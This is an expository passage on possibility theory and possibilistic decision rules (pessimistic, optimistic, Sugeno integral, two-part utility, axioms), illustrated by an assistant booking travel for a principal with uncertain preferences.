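# Possibilistic decision rules for acting on uncertain human preferences

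## Choosing for someone whose preferences are uncertain

Possibilistic decision rules are methods for choosing under uncertainty by ranking hypotheses by plausibility and results by how good they are. They belong to possibility theory, which represents incomplete information by grading how plausible each hypothesis is, rather than dividing a fixed total among the hypotheses as probability theory does. Economists, logicians and computer scientists developed the theory mostly for unknown facts about the world, such as whether a road is free of traffic. It can also help someone who must act for another person and has only a rough idea of what that person wants.

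Suppose an assistant has to book a journey to Brussels for Nora, who cannot be reached before the fares go up. The assistant is the agent, who makes the choice, and Nora is the principal, for whom the agent acts. The assistant can book a coach, a train or a plane. Destercke's *Uncertainty in preference modelling* uses a similar trip as its running example, in which a traveller weighs criteria such as cheapness and comfort and the analyst does not know the weights. Nora's assistant has narrowed her possible preferences to three hypotheses, each a complete account of what she might prefer. She chooses by price, by climate impact or by travel time. Each option has a satisfaction level under each hypothesis, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

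| Option | Price decides | Climate decides | Time decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Train | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plane | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent knew which column was Nora's, there would be nothing to discuss. The trouble is that each column has a different winner.

This table has preference hypotheses where decision theory normally has states of the world. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 2013) gives the example of a driver for whom the result of braking depends on the state of the brake. Nora's assistant knows well enough what each ticket will bring and is uncertain only about her opinion of it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but reading along a row means comparing Nora's satisfaction under different preference hypotheses. That requires an extra assumption, which needs to be examined separately.

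### Three records of the same knowledge

Suppose the assistant is fairly sure that Nora is in no hurry, and slightly inclined to think price matters most to her. There are at least three ways to represent these beliefs.

A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the hypotheses, perhaps 0.6 for price, 0.3 for climate and 0.1 for time. With a plain set, the assistant can only keep or discard each hypothesis. It would keep price and climate, discard time, and lose the slight lean towards price. A possibility distribution, written π, gives each hypothesis a grade on an ordered scale from 0 to 1. Grade 0 rules a hypothesis out, and grade 1 means that nothing known counts against it. The grades need not add up to a fixed total, and several hypotheses may share the top grade, but at least one must have it because one of the hypotheses is assumed to be true. For Nora the grades might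 be 1 for price, 0.7 for climate and 0.2 for time. A plain set is the special case in which only 0 and 1 occur.

These grades follow from the assistant's two opinions by a method that Dubois and Prade (2015) describe in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*. If the assistant holds a statement with certainty α, every hypothesis that agrees with the statement gets grade 1, and every hypothesis that contradicts it gets 1 − α. "Time does not decide", held with certainty 0.8, therefore leaves price and climate at 1 and lowers time to 0.2. "Price decides", held with certainty 0.3, leaves price at 1 and lowers climate and time to 0.7. Each hypothesis then keeps the smaller of its two grades, which gives 1 for price, 0.7 for climate and 0.2 for time. The method follows the principle of least commitment, which gives each hypothesis the highest grade that the statements allow,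 because a lower grade would claim knowledge that the assistant does not have.

### Possibility and necessity

The agent needs to assess claims as well as single hypotheses. Let A be any claim about Nora's preferences. Possibility theory attaches two numbers to it:

Π(A) = the largest π(h) among hypotheses h that make A true

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Π(A) is the possibility of the claim A, which is the grade of the most plausible hypothesis that makes A true. N(A) is the necessity of A, which measures how firmly the agent's information supports A by how implausible its denial is.

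According to the table, the claim that Nora would rather go by train than by plane is true if price decides (0.6 against 0.3) or if climate decides (1 against 0), and false if time decides. Its possibility is the larger of the possibilities of the price and climate hypotheses, 1 and 0.7, so it is 1. The time hypothesis, the only one that makes the claim false, has possibility 0.2, so the claim's necessity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Under the probability distribution above, its probability is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. With the plain set, the claim counts as settled because it is true under both remaining hypotheses.

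The claim that climate decides has possibility 0.7 but necessity 0, because the price hypothesis, which contradicts it, has possibility 1. The agent cannot dismiss a claim with the pair (0, 0.7), but has no reason to accept it. Any claim with necessity above 0 must have possibility 1. Destercke counts this among the theory's limits, because the interval from necessity to possibility always starts at 0 or ends at 1, which rules out an interval such as 0.3 to 0.6.

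Possibility theory uses maximum and minimum where probability theory uses addition. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, and the necessity of "A and B" is the smaller of the two necessities. But the necessity of "A or B" can't be calculated from the two necessities alone. For example, "price decides" has necessity 0.3 and "climate decides" has necessity 0, yet "price or climate decides" has necessity 0.8. An agent can therefore be confident that one of several hypotheses is true without being confident in any particular one. For Nora's assistant, that is enough to rank the train above the plane.

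The agent's information can also be complete, absent or contradictory, and the three records show these conditions differently.

| Condition | Probability | Plain set | Possibility distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is certainly true | Probability 1 | Every hypothesis kept makes it true | Necessity 1 |
| The claim is certainly false | Probability 0 | No hypothesis kept makes it true | Possibility 0 |
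| Total ignorance | Equal shares, here one third each | All hypotheses kept | Grade 1 for every hypothesis |
| Contradictory information | No trace after rescaling | Empty set | Highest grade below 1 |

Under total ignorance, the claim that the person prefers the train to the plane has possibility 1 and necessity 0, and so does its denial. Giving the three listed hypotheses equal probability makes the claim's probability two thirds, because two of them favour it. Whether that fairly represents total ignorance is part of the debate over expected utility.

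The same rule applies when new information contradicts what the assistant already has. Suppose a colleague tells the assistant that time is what matters to Nora this week, and the assistant gives this certainty 0.6. The message leaves time at 1 and lowers price and climate to 0.4. Taking the smaller grade for each hypothesis gives 0.4 for price, 0.4 for climate and 0.2 for time. No hypothesis is fully plausible any more. The degree of inconsistency is the gap between 1 and the highest grade, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and from it the assistant can tell that some piece of the information is wrong. Plain sets don't have degrees of inconsistency. The sets {price, climate} and {time} have no member in common, so combining them gives an empty set, from which every claim follows.

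To combine probabilities from several sources, the agent multiplies them and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Destercke argues that the resulting distribution does not record conflict between the sources. He points out that the total before rescaling does not reliably show conflict either, because it falls short of 1 even when the sources agree. For example, combining the distribution 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 with an exact copy of itself gives products that add up to 0.46. By contrast, combining a possibility distribution with its own copy by taking the minimum leaves it unchanged and shows no inconsistency. A user of probability can still add a separate model of unreliable sources, and Destercke lists richer, hierarchical models among the available repairs.

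### What the numbers mean

The grades and satisfaction levels used so far can be read on an ordinal or a cardinal scale. On an ordinal scale, the numbers only show order, so 0.8 is above 0.4, but it makes no sense to call it twice as high. Any recoding that keeps the order keeps all the information. The finishing order of a race is ordinal because it does not show how much the winner won by. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, so a step from 0.2 to 0.4 is as large as one from 0.6 to 0.8. Temperature in degrees Celsius is cardinal in this sense.

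Dubois and Prade distinguish five settings for possibility theory, ranging from a bare ranking of hypotheses, through a finite scale of grades, to the interval from 0 to 1, treated as real numbers that can be multiplied. A bare ranking cannot express that a hypothesis is impossible, because the lowest-ranked hypothesis may only be the least plausible of several possible ones. A finite scale with a marked top and bottom can express impossibility.

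On such a scale, "1 − x" reverses the order of the levels rather than subtracting, as Dubois and Prade explain in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*. The top level swaps with the bottom, the second with the second from last, and so on. The assistant could have used "barely plausible" instead of 0.2 and "nearly certain" instead of 0.8 and reached the same conclusions.

The best-known decision rule needs cardinal numbers. Expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats as the orthodox normative theory, scores an option a by

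EU(a) = the sum over all hypotheses h of p(h) × u(a, h)

where p(h) is the probability of the hypothesis and u(a, h) is the numerical utility of the option if the hypothesis is true. If the satisfaction levels in Nora's table are such utilities, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the coach scores 0.85, the train 0.71 and the plane 0.28. The agent books the coach.

Changing 0.8 to 0.95, 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.8, and leaving the rest of the table alone, keeps all the entries in the same order. But the coach now scores 0.895 and the train 0.92, so the agent books the train. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) uses a reversal of this kind to show that expected utility depends on information that the order alone does not contain. This is a serious problem if somebody invented the numbers to fill in the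 table, but not if the agent has that information, for instance from watching which gambles the principal accepts.

The maximin rule, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, needs only order. It scores an option by its worst case,

W(a) = the smallest u(a, h) over all hypotheses h

and chooses the option with the highest score. The worst cases are 0.1 for the coach, 0.5 for the train and 0 for the plane, so the agent books the train, and no recoding that keeps the order can change this.

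The drawback of maximin is that it ignores plausibility. The coach does badly only under the time hypothesis, which the assistant considers barely plausible. If that hypothesis is removed, as it is in the plain set, the worst cases become 0.8 for the coach and 0.6 for the train, so maximin picks the coach instead of the train. The booking therefore depends on a yes-or-no decision about keeping one doubtful hypothesis. The pessimistic rule of possibility theory softens that decision by making less plausible hypotheses count less against an option, but it requires comparing grades of plausibility with levels of satisfaction.

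### Where the theory came from

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle introduced the central idea in *Expectation in Economics* (1949), where he asked how surprised a person would be if a given thing happened. According to Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, he rejected using probabilities as weights for decisions, and with them the practice of adding up scores for mutually exclusive outcomes. In his scheme, as Dubois and Prade describe it in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, potential surprise runs from zero to a maximum that stands for outright rejection. At least one hypothesis must carry no surprise, and an event is as surprising as the least surprising way it could come about. Reversing this scale gives the possibility measure defined above. Researchers still use Shackle's original version, and Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential surprise theory as a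 theoretical and practical cornerstone*, applies it to risk analysis.

Two philosophers developed similar structures while working on other problems. In 1973, David Lewis ranked possible worlds by their similarity to a given world to explain sentences such as "If I were rich, I would buy a big boat". L. J. Cohen, writing on legal proof, proposed degrees of provability under which a charge and its denial can never both be provable to any extent. Likewise, a claim and its denial cannot both have necessity above zero unless the information is inconsistent.

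The name "theory of possibility" comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, in which an object can belong to a set to a degree. In *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, Zadeh (1978) wanted to capture what vague sentences convey. If John is young, and 28 fits the word "young" to degree 0.7, then the possibility that John is 28 is 0.7. Zadeh distinguished possibility from probability with the example of Hans, who can eat three eggs for breakfast with complete ease but rarely does. The possibility that Hans eats three eggs is 1, while the probability is 0.1.

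The egg example can mislead because possibility there means ease, whereas Shackle meant plausibility given what someone knows. The two differ for an agent who acts for a principal. Nora might put up with the plane quite easily, which would raise its satisfaction level, but the distribution π represents only how plausible it is that she wants to fly.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed possibility and necessity as a pair in a 1988 book. In *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, Dubois and Prade (1995) constructed a counterpart to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axiomatic treatment of expected utility, using only maximum, minimum and the reversal of an ordered scale. Under total ignorance, their criterion reduces to Wald's maximin criterion. When the agent has some knowledge, more plausible hypotheses carry more weight.

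## The pessimistic and optimistic rules

The pessimistic rule scores an option by

Pes(a) = the smallest value, over all hypotheses h, of max(1 − π(h), u(a, h))

and the agent chooses the option with the highest score. As before, π(h) is the plausibility of the hypothesis, and u(a, h) is the satisfaction level of option a if the hypothesis is true.

The term 1 − π(h) measures how implausible hypothesis h is. For each hypothesis, the rule takes the larger of this number and the option's satisfaction level. A hypothesis with plausibility 0.2 therefore can't lower the score below 0.8, however badly the option does under it. If the plausibility is 1, the rule uses the satisfaction level unchanged. The score is the smallest of these adjusted values, so an option scores high only if no plausible hypothesis makes it a bad choice.

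Nora's assistant gave plausibility 1 to the price hypothesis, 0.7 to climate and 0.2 to time. Subtracting each from 1 gives floors of 0, 0.3 and 0.8. The coach's satisfaction levels are 1, 0.8 and 0.1. Only the last is below its floor, so it rises to 0.8, and the coach's score is the lowest of the three resulting levels, 0.8. The train scores 0.6 and the plane 0.3, so the assistant books the coach.

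Maximin favoured the train while the time hypothesis was in the table, and the coach as soon as the assistant removed it. The pessimistic rule switches more gradually. It favours the coach when the plausibility of the time hypothesis is below 0.4, ranks the two equally from 0.4 to 0.5, and favours the train above 0.5. The assistant still has to judge how plausible it is that Nora is in a hurry, but a small error in that judgment matters only near these thresholds.

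The optimistic rule swaps the roles of maximum and minimum:

Opt(a) = the largest value, over all hypotheses h, of min(π(h), u(a, h))

Because the agent takes the smaller of the two numbers, a hypothesis with plausibility 0.2 can raise the score to 0.2 at most, even if the option is perfect under it. The option's score is the largest of these minimums across all hypotheses, so one hypothesis that is both plausible and favourable is enough for a high score. The coach scores 1, the train 0.7 and the plane 0.3.

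The papers that introduced these rules are about unknown states of the world, not unknown preferences. Dubois and colleagues write f(s) for the consequence of act f in state s. Here a preference hypothesis h replaces the state, and the satisfaction level u(a, h) replaces the value of the consequence.

Couceiro, Dubois, Prade and Waldhauser have made such a substitution in comparing decisions under uncertainty with decisions that weigh several criteria. Criteria replace states, and their importance weights replace the uncertainty grades. In voting, the voters replace the states. A major difference, they note, is that decisions under uncertainty usually have one common set of consequences, while each criterion has its own domain. Comparing Nora's satisfaction under different preference hypotheses raises a similar worry.

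### Four options that separate the rules

The coach wins under both rules in Nora's table, but a more abstract example shows how the rules differ. Three hypotheses, h1, h2 and h3, have plausibility 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent can choose among four options.

| Option | h1 (plausibility 1) | h2 (0.6) | h3 (0.2) | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
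| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The floors for the pessimistic scores are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Option A's levels become 1, 0.4 and 0.8, and its score is the smallest of these, 0.4. Option B's levels become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, so it scores 0.6. The ceilings for the optimistic scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. Option A's levels become 1, 0.2 and 0, and its score is the largest of these, 1. Option D's levels become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so it scores 0.6.

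The optimistic rule selects option A, which is ideal if the leading hypothesis, h1, is right and poor otherwise. The pessimistic rule selects option B, which never does very well but does tolerably under both of the hypotheses that are at least fairly plausible. Maximin ranks B, C and D equally because all three have a worst case of 0.4, even though B is better than C under h1 and h2 and equal to it under h3. The pessimistic rule separates B from C because h3 has a floor of 0.8 and cannot determine any of the four scores. It also produces a tie, between A, C and D, which needs a different fix.

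Both formulas compare a plausibility with a satisfaction level, so they assume that the two lie on one ordered scale, an assumption called commensurability. In Amgoud and Prade (2004), *Using arguments for making decisions*, plausibility and satisfaction start on separate scales, and an order-reversing map connects them. Amgoud and Prade remark that this map expresses the compromise between high plausibility and low satisfaction. The example uses the map 1 − x, which matches plausibility 0.6 with a floor of 0.4. If the agent matched it with a floor of 0.8, and h3 with a floor of 0.9, option A would score 0.8 and beat B, even though the order of the plausibilities and the order of the satisfaction levels would be unchanged. So the rule needs no probabilities or cardinal utilities, but it needs a judgment about which degree of implausibility offsets which degree of dissatisfaction.

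### Reading a score as a guarantee

The agent can state what a pessimistic score of 0.6 means without using the formula. The meaning follows from the conditions under which an option scores at least t, for any threshold t.

The score is the smallest of the adjusted values, so it reaches t exactly when every one of them does. Each adjusted value is the larger of two numbers, and it reaches t exactly when at least one of the two does. For every hypothesis, then, either 1 − π(h) is at least t or u(a, h) is at least t. The condition on plausibility is the same as π(h) ≤ 1 − t. Hypotheses that meet it need no further check. All the others have plausibility above 1 − t, and for them the satisfaction level itself must reach t. Therefore

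Pes(a) ≥ t exactly when u(a, h) ≥ t for every h with π(h) > 1 − t.

Option B's score of 0.6 therefore means that its satisfaction level is at least 0.6 under every hypothesis with plausibility above 0.4. The table lists the thresholds for all four options.

| Threshold t | Hypotheses with plausibility above 1 − t | Options that reach t under all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | h1 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.4 | h1 | A, B, C, D |
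| 0.6 | h1, h2 | B |
| 0.8 | h1, h2 | None |
| 1 | h1, h2, h3 | None |

A higher threshold is harder to reach because it requires more satisfaction under more hypotheses. For example, option A's low level under h2 does not stop it from reaching 0.4, since h2's plausibility is not above 0.6, but it does stop A from reaching 0.6. So there is no fixed line between hypotheses that matter and those that do not. As Amgoud and Prade put it, what counts as highly plausible depends on the decision.

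Under the optimistic rule, an option scores at least t exactly when some hypothesis has plausibility of at least t and gives the option satisfaction of at least t. The pessimistic rule instead requires the option to be acceptable under every sufficiently plausible hypothesis.

Amgoud and Prade turn the threshold condition into a test on goals and statements of knowledge instead of a table. Each statement has a degree of certainty and each goal has a priority. The pessimistic score of a decision is the highest t at which the decision, together with the statements whose certainty is at least t, guarantees every goal with priority above 1 − t. An agent can then explain a decision by listing the goals it guarantees and the statements the agent relied on.

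Their example concerns an umbrella on a cloudy day. Staying dry has priority 1, the highest, and not carrying anything has a lower priority σ. Clouds bring rain with certainty λ, so rain has plausibility 1 and dry weather 1 − λ. The satisfaction level of an outcome is 1 minus the priority of the most important goal it violates. Taking the umbrella guarantees staying dry but means carrying it, so it scores 1 − σ under either rule. Leaving it at home scores 0 under the pessimistic rule, because rain is fully plausible and violates the top goal. Under the optimistic rule it scores 1 − λ, because dry weather would satisfy both goals. The pessimistic agent takes the umbrella however weak the link between clouds and rain, and the optimistic agent leaves it behind whenever λ is smaller than σ.

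The same construction can supply satisfaction levels for a preference hypothesis. If the agent can list what the principal would want under that hypothesis, in order of priority, the most important wish an option violates determines its level. This requires no numerical estimate of how much the principal would enjoy each option.

### From ignorance to full knowledge

If the agent knows nothing, every hypothesis has plausibility 1 and every floor is 0. The larger of 0 and u(a, h) is u(a, h), so the pessimistic score becomes the smallest satisfaction level in the row, which is the maximin criterion. The optimistic score becomes the largest level in the row, which is the maximax criterion. The four options' optimistic scores would be 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8.

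With a plain set, a discarded hypothesis has plausibility 0 and a floor of 1, so it can't lower a score. The pessimistic rule is then maximin over the remaining hypotheses. Amgoud and Prade note that the worst of these determines the score, however unlikely it is. Intermediate grades of plausibility make the pessimistic rule milder than maximin.

At the other extreme, the agent is certain that h1 is true, and both rules return the satisfaction level under h1. Between these extremes, the satisfaction level under any fully plausible hypothesis lies between the two scores. Such a hypothesis has a floor of 0, so the pessimistic score cannot exceed the satisfaction level under it, and a ceiling of 1, so the optimistic score cannot be lower than that level. The gap between the scores shows how much the evaluation of an option depends on whether the agent is pessimistic or optimistic. The gap is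 0 for B and C, 0.2 for D and 0.6 for A.

When new information only lowers the plausibility of some hypotheses, pessimistic scores rise or stay the same because the floors rise. Option A's pessimistic score is 0 under total ignorance, 0.4 with the grades in the table, and 1 if the agent becomes certain of h1. Optimistic scores fall or stay the same because the ceilings fall.

All of this requires at least one hypothesis with plausibility 1. When a colleague's message contradicted what Nora's assistant already believed, the grades dropped to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raised the floors to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. An option that Nora would hate under every hypothesis then gets a pessimistic score of 0.6 instead of 0, and a perfect option gets an optimistic score of only 0.4. The extra 0.6 equals the degree of inconsistency. An agent that finds a contradiction like this should resolve it before relying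 on either score.

### The necessity of a vague claim

The pessimistic score is a degree of necessity. This is easiest to see when satisfaction is all or nothing. Suppose an option succeeds if its level is at least 0.6 and fails otherwise, so that every level becomes 1 or 0. The adjusted value is then 1 under a hypothesis where the option succeeds and 1 − π(h) under a hypothesis h where it fails. The smallest of these values is 1 minus the plausibility of the most plausible hypothesis under which the option fails. This is, by definition, the necessity of the claim "this option is a success". Option B fails only under h3, so its necessity is 0.8. Option A also fails under h2, which lowers its necessity to 0.4. Option D fails under h1, so its necessity is 0.

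When satisfaction comes in degrees, the claim "this option satisfies the principal" becomes vague. Under h1 it is true of option B to degree 0.6, much as "young" may fit a man of 28 to degree 0.7. In fuzzy set theory, such a claim is a fuzzy event. The pessimistic score is the necessity of this event, as Dubois and Prade point out in their 1995 paper, and the optimistic score is its possibility.

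The link between necessity and possibility also carries over, so an option's pessimistic score is 1 minus the optimistic score of its dissatisfaction levels. Option A has dissatisfaction levels of 0, 0.8 and 1. The ceilings of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 reduce these to 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The largest is 0.6, so the pessimistic score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the same as before. A pessimistic agent therefore looks for the strongest plausible complaint against each option and chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

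### The Sugeno integral

Both rules belong to a larger family, the Sugeno integrals, which take their name from the Japanese engineer Michio Sugeno. A Sugeno integral starts from a function σ that assigns a degree of confidence to every set of hypotheses. The function has to meet only three conditions: the empty set gets 0, the set of all hypotheses gets 1, and adding hypotheses to a set never lowers its degree. Necessity, possibility and probability all meet them. The integral scores an option by

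S(a) = the largest value, over all levels t, of min(t, σ(the set of hypotheses under which a reaches at least t))

For each satisfaction level, the agent finds its confidence that the option reaches that level, then takes the smaller of the level and the confidence. This value is low if either one is low, even when the other is high. The agent then keeps the largest of these values.

Consider option A with necessity as σ. The option reaches level 1 only under h1, which has necessity 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so this level contributes min(1, 0.4) = 0.4. It reaches level 0.2 under h1 or h2, which has necessity 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so this level contributes min(0.2, 0.8) = 0.2. It reaches level 0 under every hypothesis, and this level contributes 0. The largest contribution, 0.4, is the pessimistic score. With possibility as σ, level 1 has confidence 1, so the result is the optimistic score of 1. Dubois and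 colleagues prove that necessity always yields the pessimistic rule and possibility the optimistic one.

They also show that the integral is a median, the middle number of a sorted list. The list contains the satisfaction levels, including 0 and 1, and the confidence in reaching each level above 0. For option A, the levels are 0, 0.2 and 1, and the confidences are 0.8 and 0.4. The sorted list is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1, with 0.4 in the middle. Expected utility is an average, and the Sugeno integral is its counterpart on a scale where levels are ordered but the distances between them have no meaning.

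A driver's choice of route, another example from Dubois and colleagues, shows how the median behaves. One road leads to a small delay if it is free and a large delay if it is jammed. Its score is the median of three numbers: the value of a small delay, the value of a large delay and the driver's confidence that the road is free. Suppose a small delay has a value of 0.9 and a large delay has a value of 0.1. The score equals the driver's confidence when that confidence is between 0.1 and 0.9. Above 0.9, the road scores 0.9, as if it were certainly free, and below 0.1, it scores 0.1, as if a jam were certain.

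The pessimistic driver uses necessity as the measure of confidence, and the optimistic driver uses possibility. Suppose a free road has plausibility 1 and a jam 0.7. The necessity of a free road is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the pessimistic driver scores the road at 0.3. The possibility of a free road is 1, so the optimistic driver scores it at 0.9. The pessimistic driver relies on the road only with good reason to think it is free, whereas the optimistic driver relies on it unless there is good reason to think it is blocked.

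### A two-part utility for both attitudes

Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2001), in *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory*, derive the two rules from separate sets of conditions on an agent's choices. Giang and Shenoy (2001), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, criticize this separation. Expected utility theory covers both cautious and bold people, and represents a person's caution in their utilities. The possibilistic rules give each attitude its own theory, and Giang and Shenoy ask how someone who is unsure whether they are an optimist or a pessimist should choose between them.

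Both rules can give two options the same value even when one is better. Suppose one option certainly brings the worst result, while another may bring the best or the worst, both fully plausible. The pessimistic rule gives both options 0, although only the second could turn out well. The optimistic rule gives 1 to both the uncertain option and one that certainly brings the best result, although the uncertain option could turn out badly. These ties matter when an agent acts for someone else, because under the pessimistic rule an option that Nora would certainly hate can tie with one that she may well love.

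Giang and Shenoy's remedy measures every result by two numbers instead of one. The pair (λ, μ) stands for a reference prospect that can end only in the best result, with possibility λ, or the worst, with possibility μ. At least one of the two numbers must be 1. The best result is (1, 0) and the worst is (0, 1). *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (Weng, 2005) states the order on these pairs most simply: one pair is at least as good as another if its λ is no smaller and its μ is no larger. Because one number is always 1, any two pairs are comparable and the pairs form a single line. It runs from (1, 0) down to (1, 1) as the worst result becomes more possible, and from there to (0, 1) as the best result becomes less possible. Six levels of possibility, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, give eleven pairs.

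To score an option, the agent first replaces each satisfaction level by the pair that it considers equally good. It then applies the optimistic formula to each half of the pair separately:

λ(a) = the largest value, over all hypotheses h, of min(π(h), λ(a, h))

μ(a) = the largest value, over all hypotheses h, of min(π(h), μ(a, h))

The agent's attitude to uncertainty affects the ranking only through its choice of pairs. If it replaces every level v by (1, 1 − v), the option's score is (1, 1 − Pes(a)), which gives the pessimistic ranking. If it uses (v, 1) instead, the score is (Opt(a), 1), which gives the optimistic ranking. Other choices use both halves of the line, and the table also includes one of these as an illustration.

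| Satisfaction level | Pessimistic pairs | Optimistic pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 0.8 | (1, 0.2) | (0.8, 1) | (1, 0.4) |
| 0.6 | (1, 0.4) | (0.6, 1) | (1, 0.8) |
| 0.4 | (1, 0.6) | (0.4, 1) | (0.8, 1) |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.8) | (0.2, 1) | (0.4, 1) |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The bottom row shows why the pessimistic rule has an awkward case. With pessimistic pairs, the worst result is worth as much as a prospect in which the best result is still fully possible. The top row shows the corresponding problem for the optimistic rule. The mixed pairs avoid both problems because they put the best and worst results at the ends of the line.

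With the mixed pairs, option A's levels under h1, h2 and h3 become (1, 0), (0.4, 1) and (0, 1). Capping the numbers in each pair at the plausibility of h1, h2 and h3 (1, 0.6 and 0.2) gives (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0.2), and taking the largest number in each position gives (1, 0.6). Option B gets (1, 0.8), while C and D both get (0.8, 1). The ranking is A, then B, then C and D tied. The pessimistic ranking instead has B alone at the top, and the optimistic one ties D with B.

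The two-part utility is therefore more general than either rule, but it requires more information. For each satisfaction level, someone has to judge which mixture of the best and worst outcomes is equally good, and the agent can't get that judgment from a principal it can't reach. The pairs also express satisfaction in grades of possibility, so the commensurability assumption remains.

Giang and Shenoy suspected that reporting an option's pessimistic and optimistic scores side by side would not achieve the same thing. Weng worked out how the two approaches are related. If the agent drops the requirement that one number in each pair be 1, and replaces level v by (v, 1 − v), the formula returns (Opt(a), 1 − Pes(a)), which gives both scores. But these pairs no longer have a single order from worst to best. For example, if option A gets (1, 0.6) and option B gets (0.6, 0.4), A has the better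 chance of the best result but also the greater danger of the worst. The agent must then decide which number takes precedence. If it puts the danger first, it follows the pessimistic rule with the optimistic score as a tie-breaker.

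## The axioms behind the rules

Decision theorists use representation theorems to justify scoring formulas that could otherwise look arbitrary. They list conditions, called axioms, on how an agent ranks its options, and prove that a ranking meets all of them exactly when a formula of a certain form produces it. Anyone who rejects the formula must therefore reject at least one axiom. Observers can also check the axioms against a person's choices, and *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* presents its axioms as an operationally testable description of the theory.

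When an agent acts for a principal, the axioms apply to the agent's ranking. Nora's preferences enter only through the hypotheses about her. A condition may therefore suit Nora when she gambles for herself but not an assistant who gambles on her behalf, or vice versa.

Below, L ≽ M means the agent ranks L at least as high as M, L ≻ M means it ranks L strictly higher, and L ∼ M means it ranks them equally.

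### Ranking lotteries

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from conditions on how a person ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Dubois and Prade replaced the probabilities with grades of possibility. A possibilistic lottery L gives each outcome x a possibility L(x), and at least one outcome has possibility 1.

If the uncertainty is about preferences, the outcomes are satisfaction levels. L(x) is then the plausibility of the most plausible hypothesis under which the option has exactly level x. In the earlier example with four options, hypotheses h1, h2 and h3 had plausibility 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and option B had levels 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 under them. As a lottery, B assigns possibility 1 to level 0.6 and possibility 0.2 to level 0.4.

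The agent can also face a lottery over lotteries. The mixture (λ/L, μ/M) leads to L with possibility λ and to M with possibility μ, where at least one of λ and μ is 1. The possibility of each outcome x is

max(min(λ, L(x)), min(μ, M(x)))

Suppose a booking site might deliver option C, which has level 0.4 under every hypothesis, when the agent orders B. If this mistake has possibility 0.3, the mixture (1/B, 0.3/C) assigns possibility 1 to level 0.6 and possibility 0.3 to level 0.4. Its pessimistic score is 0.6, the same as B's. If instead C has possibility 1 and B has possibility 0.3, the score is 0.4, the same as C's. An expected-utility agent would always rank a mixture of two lotteries of unequal value strictly between them.

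*On Axiomatic Foundations for Qualitative Decision Theory* (Zapico, 2003) characterizes the pessimistic rule with four axioms.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | ≽ is complete and transitive | The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its comparisons are consistent |
| Uncertainty aversion | If L(x) ≤ M(x) for every x, then L ≽ M | Making outcomes more possible never improves a lottery |
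| Independence | If L ∼ M, then (λ/L, μ/K) ∼ (λ/M, μ/K) | Equally good lotteries can replace each other inside a mixture |
| Continuity | For every L there is a λ such that L ∼ (1/b, λ/w) | Every lottery is as good as one where the best outcome is fully possible and the worst is possible to some degree |

By the representation theorem, a ranking of lotteries satisfies these axioms if and only if it is the ranking by pessimistic score for some choice of a finite scale of satisfaction levels, an assignment of levels to outcomes, and an order-preserving map from grades of plausibility to levels. The assignment must use both ends of the scale, and the map must reach every level.

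The proof from axioms to formula replaces each outcome with a simpler equivalent. By continuity, every outcome x is as good as a lottery (1/b, λₓ/w), and a larger λₓ means a worse outcome. By independence, the agent can substitute these lotteries for the outcomes of L. The result contains only b and w. The best outcome has possibility 1, and the worst has possibility

the largest value, over all outcomes x, of min(L(x), λₓ)

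By uncertainty aversion, a lottery of this kind never improves when w becomes more possible, so the agent can rank L by this number, with lower being better. Setting u(x) = 1 − λₓ and subtracting this number from 1 gives the smallest value of max(1 − L(x), u(x)), which is the pessimistic score. For option B, levels 0.6 and 0.4 have λₓ equal to 0.4 and 0.6. Capping these at the levels' possibilities, 1 and 0.2, gives 0.4 and 0.2. The larger is 0.4, so B's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

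In the other direction, the formula satisfies the axioms. Raising a possibility can only lower a floor, which gives uncertainty aversion. Independence holds because the score of a mixture depends only on λ, μ and the scores of its two parts:

Pes(λ/L, μ/M) = min(max(1 − λ, Pes(L)), max(1 − μ, Pes(M)))

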